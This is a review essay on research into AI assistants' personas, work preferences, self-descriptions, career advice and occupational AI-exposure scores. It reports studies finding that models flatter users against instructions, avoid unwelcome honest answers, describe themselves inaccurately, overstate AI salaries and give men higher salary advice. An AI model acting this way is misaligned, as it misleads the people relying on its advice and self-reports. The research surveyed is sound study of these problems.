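Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis comes from pretraining by extracting it from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and using it to steer the corresponding base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave them sentence openings to complete. Three were about purpose ("My job is to", "My purpose is to" and "I exist to") and two were about character ("I would describe myself as" and "People would say I am"). Each base model completed each opening 400 times at every steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the completions in a few words, then sorted them into categories.

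As the researchers steered harder towards the Assistant, more completions came from speakers in supportive and professional roles, such as therapists and consultants, and significantly fewer described a spiritual or religious purpose. The speakers also became friendlier, kinder and more helpful. In Gemma they became less outgoing and less anxious, and in Llama less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters present in the base model, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

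This is the best available evidence that a model inherits a working role from pretraining. The base models had no training as assistants, so post-training can't have taught them these phrases. Lu and colleagues got a consistent result when they ran the finished Gemma's role-play answers through base Gemma and found nearly the same main patterns. Their test is less demanding because the base model only had to process the characters, not produce them. The trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced from pretraining into finished assistants also support this conclusion.

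The choice of roles probably influenced the result, though. The axis is what remains after subtracting the average role, and the list of roles includes prophets, pilgrims and hermits, so steering away from that average could reduce religious completions almost by construction. The rise in therapists is harder to explain this way, because the list also includes counsellors, caregivers and healers.

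The experiment provides much less evidence about AI marketing, partly because of how its prompts begin. Companies seldom write product copy in the first person singular. A software vendor's page is more likely to begin with "Our platform" than "I exist to", so the prompts favour text in which people talk about themselves. The purpose categories also didn't include AI or software, so a completion in a chatbot's voice would probably have counted as "other". Lu and colleagues chose the categories after summarising the completions, so such voices were presumably rare. An opening such as "This AI assistant is designed to" might have produced a very different role.

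The completions may still draw heavily on another kind of marketing, in which professionals advertise their own services. "My job is to help you find your dream home" is the sort of sentence an estate agent puts on a website, and the "professional" category covered estate agents, recruiters and sales staff as well as lawyers and accountants. Therapists, coaches and consultants also advertise themselves in the first person. The completions don't show whether a base model learned to write as a helpful professional largely from this advertising or from novels, forums and training manuals. Both base models date from mid-2024, so their training text predates much of the recent marketing of AI agents as digital staff.

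The web has far more text in some languages than in others, which allows a rough natural comparison. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. They compared each axis with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The scores ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separate English runs scored 0.97. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl tended to have an axis closer to the English one (rank correlation 0.77).

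Languages with more web text tended to score higher, as one would expect if pretraining text shapes the Assistant. But a language with little web text may also get little post-training, and Yoo and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Chinese was an exception, scoring only 0.62 despite having one of the largest shares of web text. Qwen's developer is Chinese, and the researchers suggest that training the model to avoid politically sensitive topics may have altered its Chinese persona. When they looked for the words most closely tied to each axis, the best match in 26 languages was "recommendations" or "policies", which sound more like office work than sales.

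### Which work models choose

Researchers have also asked models what work they would like. In *The Career Interests of Large Language Models*, Hua, Cheng and Zhu (2024) gave four models a 60-item questionnaire from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The questionnaire uses people's ratings of work tasks to score their interest in six kinds of work. For all four models, the top three were Social (helping and teaching), Artistic and Investigative. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 4.46 out of 5 for Artistic work and 2.72 for Conventional work (routine office tasks). Enterprising work, such as selling and managing, was not in any model's top three, though one might expect it to be if business writing had shaped the models' interests.

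These answers are weak evidence of what the models learned from the web. The models' interests did not match the tasks they rated themselves as good at, and four versions of GPT-3.5 released within a year had significantly different profiles. Those differences seem more likely to come from changes in post-training than from changes in web text. The questions were also hypothetical, so a model could claim to like teaching without having to do any.

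Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choice a real one. They offered 20 models from ten companies two tasks at a time, and the model had to name one and then start doing it. In one experiment, the tasks came from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, with 20 from each of nine industries. Each model made 720 choices between tasks from different industries. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where the probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ depends on the gap between their ratings:

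$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_i - E_j)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%. The calculation also corrects for a tendency to pick whichever task comes first (or second), which was strong in several models.

Professional, scientific and technical services had the highest rating. Real estate had the lowest, and retail and finance were also rated negatively. Manufacturing and health care were close to neutral. The models agreed only moderately, with typical rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs showed no agreement.

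Another experiment used questions, most of them from Quora. Models preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and avoided recommending products, making ethical judgments, and answering questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all the models preferred a set of "leisure" questions to all others. Wang and colleagues had written these to draw out the kind of prose that models produce when told to write whatever they like. That prose is quite uniform, and of 400 such essays, 336 were contemplative, often on subjects like memory, attention and silence.

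The third experiment let models choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. When both versions required the same amount of writing, models usually chose the short one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. The difference was larger in more capable models.

This aversion to tedium fits poorly with the idea that models learned their role from AI marketing. Vendors typically promise that software will do the dull work and free people to be creative. A model that had adopted this role should be at least as willing to sort a long list of words as to write a page of metaphors. The low ratings for retail, real estate and product recommendations also don't suggest a model keen to sell things. Still, a model could have learned the vendors' claim as a fact without acting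 on it.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences "emergent" and argue that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers reward models for doing tedious tasks because customers want those tasks automated, and nothing in training obviously discourages work on property. A preference for technical tasks is less surprising, given how heavily developers train models to code, but the models preferred explaining concepts over troubleshooting.

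The lack of an obvious cause in post-training doesn't show that web text is the cause. Tasks from different industries differ in many ways, and the real estate tasks might involve more paperwork. Wang and colleagues also had no base models to compare with the finished ones.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used earlier checkpoints to trace the origin of a different preference, and its result points to post-training. In the test, which Marks and colleagues proposed, the model predicts a user's coin flip that decides whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task. A neutral predictor gives each side 50%, but some post-trained models favour the side that leads to the harmless task. In OLMo 3, this bias appeared at the DPO stage of one version's post-training and at no stage of another's. However, developers deliberately train models to avoid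 harm, so a preference between industries could have a different origin.

### Whether self-descriptions match behaviour

A sceptic could argue that a model's statements about itself are phrases it learned in post-training, with little connection to what it does. If so, post-training should make the answers steadier, and the answers should predict behaviour poorly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found both. On personality questionnaires, the post-trained versions of six small models scored as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base versions, and their answers on the main personality traits varied 40% less from one attempt to the next.

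The researchers then gave 12 post-trained models tasks that measured behaviour such as risk-taking, social bias and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a questionnaire trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had no clear effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the expected direction, so the mismatch between questionnaire answers and behaviour may vary by model.

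Human personality tests might measure the wrong things in a language model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, with very consistent results. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies. The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at 0.40, though even that figure is uncertain with so few models.

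Contreras also found that models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. Researchers who relied on AI judges alone would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

The mismatch also appears outside questionnaires. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models denied having a self but strongly favoured their own names in word-association tasks.

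So there is good reason to distrust questionnaires, including the one on career interests. The objection is weaker for the "My job is to" experiment, which used base models, and for Wang and colleagues' results, since their models had to start the work they chose. Self-descriptions can also affect a model's behavior when they are part of its training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that models made different choices after being trained on purely factual statements about what they are.

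None of these questionnaires covered replacing workers, but their results on other traits give little reason to trust an assistant's assurances about it.

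## What models recommend to people choosing a career: audits of advice

Few people ask an assistant about its economic role, but many ask it what to study or which job to take. Researchers can audit this advice by asking many models the same questions and comparing the answers. This avoids much of the trouble with questionnaires, because the advice is itself the behaviour they want to study.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) is the most detailed audit of how models present AI as an option for the user. It first appeared in January 2026 and was later heavily revised, with newer models and new experiments.

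### How often AI makes the list

In the revised version, the researchers put 100 questions to 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote five basic questions on each of four subjects (careers, study, investments and start-ups) and phrased each one five ways. Every question asked for five items, as in "What are the top 5 career paths right now?", and none mentioned AI. This produced 1,100 lists, 275 of them about careers. The researchers counted a list as including AI if any item contained a term such as "machine learning", "prompt engineering" or a compound beginning with "AI".

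| Subject | Lists that include AI (%) | Average position of AI when listed |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99 | 1.02 |
| Study | 99 | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61 | 1.74 |
| Investments | 41 | 1.32 |
| All four | 75 | 1.23 |

The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite 4.1 to 86% for Google's Gemma 4. When AI was included, it nearly always came first or second of the five, whereas random placement would give an average position of 3.

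The start-up figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten of the 25 start-up questions asked for software ideas, and an item like "AI-powered invoicing" would count as AI even though the business is mainly about invoices. The career questions are a better test because they cover the whole economy, but their result is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 76%.

Trabelsi and colleagues called this pattern a bias in the first version of their paper and prominence in the revised version. "Prominence" is more accurate, because there is no official list of the five best careers to compare the models' lists with. In the first version, they argued that some models named AI so predictably that it looked like a fixed default rather than a real assessment of the alternatives. But models also give identical answers when the answer is right, as when they all name Paris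 as the capital of France.

### Asking for "the best right now"

Every question was about the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options and included a phrase such as "right now" or "these days". This wording favours whatever is growing fast and in the news. Someone who asked for dependable careers, or careers that suit a patient person, might hear much less about AI.

The researchers checked how much the phrasing mattered by leaving out one of the five versions at a time. The share of lists that included AI stayed between 72% and 77%, but each phrasing supplied only a fifth of the lists, so leaving one out could not change the average by much. Those two figures imply that one phrasing produced AI in about 88% of its lists and another in about 69%. The wording therefore changed the result by nearly 20 percentage points, even though all five phrasings asked for the best.

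The questions also gave no details about the person asking. Real users mention their exam results, their children or the town they don't want to leave. A school-leaver who likes animals and hates screens would presumably get a different list, and the experiment can't show whether AI would still be on it. The 61% is best read as the rate at which models suggest AI to an anonymous person who asks what is in demand.

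### Salary estimates and real pay

Pay can be checked against records, so researchers can use it to test for bias as well as prominence. US employers who want to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must file details of the job with the Department of Labor, which publishes them. Trabelsi and colleagues used a language model to sort the job titles in records for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 into AI and non-AI. An expert classified 200 of the titles without seeing the model's labels and reached the same answer on 190.

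The team then matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 others from the same year, occupation code, state and industry. The matched jobs also had the same official wage level, a rough measure of seniority. Each of the 11 models saw a job's title, occupation, city and industry, but not the employer or the pay, and estimated the yearly salary. If $\hat{w}$ is the estimate and $w$ the recorded wage, the percentage error is

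$$e = 100 \times \frac{\hat{w} - w}{w}.$$

The models overestimated pay for AI jobs by 11.0% on average and pay for the matched jobs by 3.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points (confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8). The gap was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Matched jobs can still differ in ways the matching misses, such as city. The researchers therefore took the 495 cases where a single AI job matched a single non-AI job and swapped the titles. Each model estimated the pay for each job under both titles, with everything else unchanged. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

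| Job (invented) | Recorded pay | Estimate as "Software Engineer" | Estimate as "Machine Learning Engineer" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer, Austin | $120,000 | $125,000 | $138,000 | +10.4% |
| Machine learning engineer, Dallas | $123,200 | $130,000 | $143,000 | +10.0% |

In this example, the AI title raises the model's estimate by about 10.2% on average, but the machine learning engineer actually earns only 2.7% more. The model therefore overstates the engineer's pay relative to the other job's by about 7.3% ($1.102 / 1.027 \approx 1.073$). The jobs are invented, but the 10.2% and 2.7% figures are the actual averages across all 495 pairs and 11 models.

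Someone could act on this error. On these averages, the models' estimates would lead a software engineer earning $120,000 and considering retraining in machine learning to expect a raise of about $12,000, while the records suggest a raise closer to $3,200.

### Objections to the salary test

The visa records cover only part of the labour market, since H-1B jobs normally require a degree and an employer willing to sponsor foreign staff. The matching narrows the sample further by keeping only occupations in which some job titles mention AI and others don't. The result therefore applies to skilled, largely technical work, and could be quite different for a hospital administrator with "AI" in their job title.

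The application forms also leave out most shares and bonuses, which can be a large part of an AI engineer's income. Websites and news articles often quote total pay. A model that had learned those totals would overestimate the recorded salary by more for AI jobs than for other jobs, even if it did not overrate AI jobs.

It is also unclear which wage the benchmark measures. The paper's appendix calls it the "annual prevailing wage", which in US visa rules means the usual pay for an occupation in a given area and at a given level, whatever title the employer chooses. If the researchers used the term in that sense, matched jobs would automatically have almost the same benchmark, and any real premium for AI skills would look like overestimation. However, the appendix also refers to a "reported wage", and the researchers kept only applications that gave a single pay figure instead of a range,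 which suggests that they used the pay employers offered. This uncertainty affects the 2.7% premium but not the 10.2% effect of swapping titles, which does not depend on the benchmark.

Trabelsi and colleagues also point out that they swapped whole job titles, not just the word "AI", and that nobody knows the true salary for a job with a swapped title. The models did not see the official wage level, so the title was one of their few clues to seniority. If "Machine Learning Engineer" sounds more senior than "Programmer Analyst", it is reasonable to estimate a higher salary.

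Despite these doubts, the salary test is the best evidence that models rate AI options too favourably. The error is in the same direction for every model, and it remains when the researchers give each matched group equal weight or exclude the model that sorted the titles.

A model could exaggerate AI salaries and still be right to include AI among the careers it suggests. The 2.7% premium is the difference in pay between people in the same occupation, such as two kinds of software developer. A teenager choosing between machine learning and nursing faces a much larger difference in pay, and may reasonably care more about demand in ten years than about wages in 2025.

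### Forecasting the output of degree programmes

In the revised paper's third experiment, models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a US college programme had awarded in a given year. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 304 records of AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and information security, using official data for 2022 to 2024. The prompts included the programme's name, a short description, the type and size of the institution, and the number of awards in the previous year.

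About a third of the programmes had made no awards, so calculating an ordinary percentage error for them would mean dividing by zero. The researchers instead added one to both the model's estimate and the actual count before dividing, so a programme that made 9 awards when the model estimated 11 would have a ratio of $(11+1)/(9+1) = 1.2$. After they adjusted for the previous year's awards, this ratio was 28% higher for AI programmes than for the matched ones, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 46%.

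Much of the gap could arise because AI programmes were more often new, and a new degree has few graduates for its first few years, however popular it is. When the researchers kept only programmes with a record from the previous year, the gap fell to 15% and was barely distinguishable from zero. The gap also varied between models. It was 92% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 9% for Grok 4.3, and chance could explain the result for five of the 11 models. When the team analysed the years separately, only 2024 showed a clear gap.

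This test has less bearing on careers than the salary test because it concerns the size of a programme, and a student deciding whether to enrol would want to know what happens to its graduates. It still suggests that the overestimation extends beyond pay. The comparison with computer science alone gave a similar figure (39%), though from only 84 records.

### What changed from the first version

In late 2025 and early 2026, the first version tested 17 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It separated closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, from open-weight models, which anyone can download.

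| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Models asked for lists | 17 | 11 |
| Career lists that include AI | 84% (closed), 60% (open-weight) | 61% (all) |
| Extra overestimation of AI salaries | 10.3 points (closed), 4.2 points (open-weight) | 7.5 points (all) |
| Swapping only the job title | Not tested | +10.2% |
| Forecasts of degrees awarded | Not tested | 28% more overestimated for AI |
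| Internal representations | 12 models | Not included |

In the experiment that disappeared, the researchers gave 12 open-weight models the names of 14 academic fields and a set of short phrases, such as "The leading academic discipline" and "The most disappointing academic discipline". They used cosine similarity to measure how close each model's internal state for each field was to its state for each phrase. "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest field on average, whether the phrases were flattering, neutral or insulting.

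A measure that puts AI nearest to both "leading" and "most disappointing" can't show that a model favours AI. Trabelsi and colleagues interpreted the result as centrality, meaning that AI is a typical example of a field and so might be a likely continuation of many different prompts. But Earth Science ranked second, and nobody has reported that models steer people towards careers in geology. The conclusions are stronger without this experiment.

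The difference between closed and open-weight models has also shrunk. In the first version, closed models included AI in 88% of all lists and open-weight models in 75%. The paper's summary of its findings gave the ratio as 1.7, but these figures give about 1.2. Averaging the revised results for individual models gives 78% and 74%. For salaries, the extra overestimation now averages 7.0 points for closed models and 7.8 for open-weight ones, although DeepSeek accounts for much of the open-weight average.

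This affects the explanation as well as the numbers. The first version suggested that post-training in closed models may reward answers that present AI as a "safe, modern, high-value" default, because users rate them as helpful. It also mentioned differences in training data, instruction training and deployment. The researchers tested none of these causes. Their main reason to suspect post-training was the gap between closed and open-weight models, so the argument is weaker now that the gap has mostly disappeared. Post-training could still be responsible, since open-weight assistants go through it too, and the audit included no base models, which might have settled the question. Other researchers have since looked for the cause by comparing a model at successive stages of its training.

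### Advice that depends on who is asking

Audits can also change one detail about the user instead of the job. This gives a simpler benchmark, because two candidates with identical qualifications should get the same advice about what salary to ask for. The right effect of an AI job title is unknown, since AI jobs may really pay more than others.

Language models often suggest different salaries to users of different sex, ethnicity or migrant status. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts in which users briefly describe themselves, such as "I am a female", and ask what salary to request for a specialist's job in Denver. It compared these groups across five fields, two levels of seniority and four models. In 111 of 400 comparisons, the suggested salaries differed by more than chance would explain. Women often received lower figures than men,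 and refugees mostly received lower figures than expatriates.

The researchers then combined the descriptions that had drawn the highest average salaries into one persona and those that had drawn the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The comparison was deliberately extreme, and few users would describe themselves so fully in one message. But an assistant that retains earlier conversations may already have all of these details.

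These differences barely appeared in a standard knowledge test. When Sorokovikova and colleagues told models to answer exam questions as a woman, a refugee or another persona, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. A developer who checked only exam scores would have missed the problem with the salary advice.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* that the gender differences go beyond pay. In their larger experiment, four models answered 80,000 queries about job negotiations that indicated the candidate's gender only through first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915.

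The models also ranked 25 terms a candidate might negotiate. They placed remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although no query mentioned children or preferences. The pattern closely followed the views of 500 American adults about which terms suit a caregiver and which suit a breadwinner (rank correlation −0.71).

One would expect that correlation if models had learned a stereotype from human writing. People who judged the models' answers in post-training could also have passed it on, and Born and colleagues say that their audit cannot separate the two sources. They also consider whether the models correctly predicted what women and men tend to want, but argue that applying a group's average to someone who has stated no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate.

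*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a related audit, examined which values models favour when a career decision involves a trade-off. It used 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, 1,760 of them from a careers forum. Each offered two options, such as staying in a secure job or leaving for a more interesting one. GPT-4o labelled the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped more than 2,000 labels into four broad values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked an option in every dilemma.

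For each pair of values, Chen and colleagues calculated how often a model chose one over the other when the two conflicted. All three models preferred exploration and growth to benevolence and connection, both overall and on the careers forum. Overall, they also preferred growth to security and stability. They chose growth more often in the careers dilemmas than in those from a women's advice forum.

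A general preference for growth could contribute to AI's prominence, since AI is an obvious answer for anyone who puts opportunity ahead of security. This preference is common in business writing, but also in self-help books and graduation speeches. The study did not test where the preference came from or compare the models' choices with those of human advisers. It also reduced each option to a single value, which is a crude description of a decision to leave a job.

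### Whether people follow the advice

These findings matter little unless people act on the advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user. Users sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of them, and 26% of those conversations were about work and careers, or about one in 65 overall. Anthropic notes that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead.

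*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and even for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations the rate was 60%. Following the advice did not improve people's well-being.

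These figures are self-reported, and they include people who were already going to take the recommended step, such as updating their CV. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested the effect of advice more carefully, using a real decision about money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity, after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, to another person or to nobody. Neither kind of advice changed their decisions. Making a small donation is very different from choosing a career, but the result is a good reason not to treat the 75% as a measure of influence.

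People also seem to respond to the reasons an assistant gives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants seldom adopted poorly justified moral advice. That tendency may not protect them much from an assistant recommending AI, because plausible reasons for doing so are easy to find.

Only one of these trials dealt with careers, and its result was unexpected. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their career plans. Some talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in a plain online form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the assistant ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. A month later, they were also exploring a wider range of careers.

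To find out why, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 turns of conversation. The assistant praised participants in half of its turns, despite instructions not to flatter them, but the praise was not linked to the outcome. The form asked for each decision once, while the assistant asked again when someone hesitated, and the participants it pressed most for a decision ended up with the most doubt. The researchers did not assign this pressure at random, so the assistant may have pressed some people more because they were already unsure.

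The trial varied the format of the advice rather than the recommendation, so it can't show what happens when an assistant favours AI jobs. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias, used a method that would suit the question. Participants used a model to help them write a career plan for a person described in a short biography, then reported which occupation they had recommended and how much the AI had influenced their choice. Researchers could give half the participants a model that readily suggests AI careers and the other half one that doesn't, then compare the occupations they recommend. No known study has done this, or has followed real job-seekers after they received the two kinds of advice.

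## Which jobs models say AI will take: ratings and their disagreements

Career advice depends partly on what AI will do to each job, and economists now often use language models to estimate this. Since 2023 they have had models rate how much AI could help with thousands of work tasks, then turned the ratings into scores for occupations. They did this to learn about jobs, but several teams have now had different models rate the same work, which shows how much the estimates depend on the model.

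### How a model rates a job

Researchers usually split an occupation into tasks, typically from the O\*NET database, have a model score each task against a written rubric, and average the scores. The average measures the occupation's exposure to AI but doesn't forecast job losses.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, set the pattern. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI, gave similar rubrics to human raters and to an early version of GPT-4. A task got the label E1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. It got E2 if that would require extra software built around the model, and E0 if neither would be enough. If $p_1$ is the share of an occupation's tasks labelled E1 and $p_2$ the share labelled E2, the occupation's exposure is

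$$\text{exposure} = p_1 + w\,p_2,$$

where $w$ is the credit given to software that someone would still have to build. The team tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and preferred 0.5 because those tasks need further investment before anyone saves time.

The example below uses an invented bookkeeper with four equally important tasks. (The published scores count an occupation's core tasks double.)

| Task | Label | $w=0$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=1$ |
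|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write reminders to customers who pay late | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match bank payments to invoices in the firm's system | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Prepare the monthly tax return from the firm's records | E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Count the cash from the tills | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | **0.25** | **0.50** | **0.75** |

An exposure of 0.5 can mean that AI saves less than half of the bookkeeper's time. If each task takes ten hours of a forty-hour week, halving the time spent on reminders saves five hours, or 12.5%. If someone also built the software for the two E2 tasks, the saving would rise to fifteen hours, or 37.5%. The score doesn't show whether the firm would then cut the bookkeeper's hours or find other work to fill them.

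The headline figures depend heavily on the choice of weight. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Counting the extra software in full raised this to as much as 49%. The best-known figure, that 19% of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, counts that software at half weight.

Eloundou and colleagues warned that GPT-4's labels were sensitive to the rubric's wording. When they gave it two versions of the rubric, it chose the same label 76% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 65.6% of the time, after the team had adjusted its instructions to improve agreement with a set of human labels. They therefore used the human ratings for their main results, but didn't treat either set of ratings as the truth.

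Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced the 2023 scores through studies by universities, governments and AI companies up to 2026, and found that these studies often left out the original warnings. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, the vast majority of recent headline-making studies of AI and jobs rely on a single set of scores that GPT-4 produced.

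### The same rubric with newer models

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tests the 2023 rubric with different raters, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, according to the summary in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). Average exposure ranged from 0.14 with Gemini's ratings to 0.51 with Claude's, a 3.6-fold difference.

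The models agreed on labels roughly as often as GPT-4 agreed with people, or with itself under a reworded rubric, which makes their level of agreement less surprising. The difference in their averages is more serious, because random disagreements would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, and these models differed in a consistent direction.

The averages appear to count direct exposure only ($w=0$). The Financial Times reports that GPT-5's scores were about twice GPT-4's. GPT-4's average with the half weight was already 0.34, so GPT-5's would be about 0.68, well above the highest figure. With $w=0$, a score depends on how the model separates tasks that a chatbot can do alone from tasks that need more software. If a rater decides that the bookkeeper could paste the firm's records into a chatbot to prepare the tax return, that task moves from E2 to E1 and direct exposure doubles from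 0.25 to 0.50.

Models can differ widely in how they rate individual occupations. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%. Lund and colleagues note that the largest disagreements were over supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, apparently because it judged that AI tools could manage people, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. Ratings were more stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work.

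Newer models might give higher scores because AI has improved. The rubric describes a language model available "via ChatGPT", and the models available that way in early 2023 were much weaker than those available when Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise. The newer models' training text also contains information about AI's abilities that GPT-4's did not. Higher scores would then be reasonable, but AI's improvement can't explain why Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, which are close in age, gave the lowest and highest averages.

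### Agreement on order, disagreement on level

Two models can rank jobs in the same order but give them different exposure scores. Suppose one gives a plasterer 0.1, a nurse 0.2 and a bookkeeper 0.4, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The rank correlation is 1, but a newspaper that counts any job above 0.5 as "at risk" would list none of the three using the first model's scores and two using the second's.

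In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) had nine models rate 44 common work activities, such as selling or solving problems, in each of 25 groups of occupations. They then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. Rank correlations between models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

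Running the same model again barely changed its ranking of jobs. Switching to another version from the same developer changed the ratings as much as switching developers did, so a study that uses only the latest model from each company could underestimate how much models disagree.

These correlations are hard to reconcile with Yin's statement, in Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, that the models' rankings in her own study "barely correlate with each other". The rubrics were similar, although Henseke and colleagues required a time saving of only 25% and let models assign probabilities to several labels, which avoids a sudden jump in score when a borderline task changes label. Their activities and occupation groups were also much broader, which averages out disagreements about particular jobs. None of their nine raters was a Claude model, so their results would not reflect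 Claude's unusual ratings of managers, if later versions still give them.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found much closer agreement between models. They had models rate how easily developers could train AI to do each task by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Tasks that a model judged to need a physical body scored zero. The model gave every other task eight separate scores, including how easily someone could check the result and how easily a computer could simulate the setting. Across 894 occupations, scores from the main rater, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a correlation of 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. The average scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100.

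Some of that agreement is easy to achieve. About 44% of tasks failed the physical test, and the models agreed on that test for roughly 94% of tasks. Any sensible rater will put dishwashers and stonemasons at the bottom, and that alone produces a high correlation across the whole economy. When tasks that need a body are excluded, the correlation between this index and the 2023 index drops from 0.912 to 0.379. The three models may also agree less about office jobs, although their agreement is unlikely to fall that far, since all three used the same rubric.

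The rubric probably explains much of the remaining difference from Yin's results. A model can score eight defined features without judging what software someone might build or what counts as using a chatbot alone. But Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also used newer models, which may be more alike than the older ones. Having the three models that Yin and colleagues tested use the same rubric would help separate the two explanations.

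*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) provides better evidence on the role of imagined software. Seven open-weight models rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, using an updated version of the 2023 labels that spelled out what the AI system could do. Most of the difference between their labels and GPT-4's concerned tasks that would need further software. After the researchers adjusted the ratings to fit records of how people use Claude, their index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index at $w=0.5$, and more at $w=0$. The same ratings can therefore support the claim that exposure is higher than economists thought or the claim that it is lower. No data can settle which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much to count software that is only a possibility.

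### Which conclusions survive a change of model

Economists mostly use exposure scores to test whether employment or pay has changed more in exposed occupations. A change in the overall level of the scores often matters little, because the test depends on which jobs score higher than others, but a change in how the jobs rank can reverse the result.

Yin and colleagues analyzed the same employment records using different models' ratings of exposure to AI. In US county data, greater exposure went with a statistically significant fall in employment under one model's ratings, but with a rise small enough to be chance under another's. Estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold in size.

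Henseke and colleagues repeated two British analyses with each of their nine raters:

| Question | Result across nine models | Share of uncertainty due to choice of model |
|---|---|---|
| Has pay in more exposed occupations fallen relative to others since 2022? | Yes with all nine, by about 2% | About 5% |
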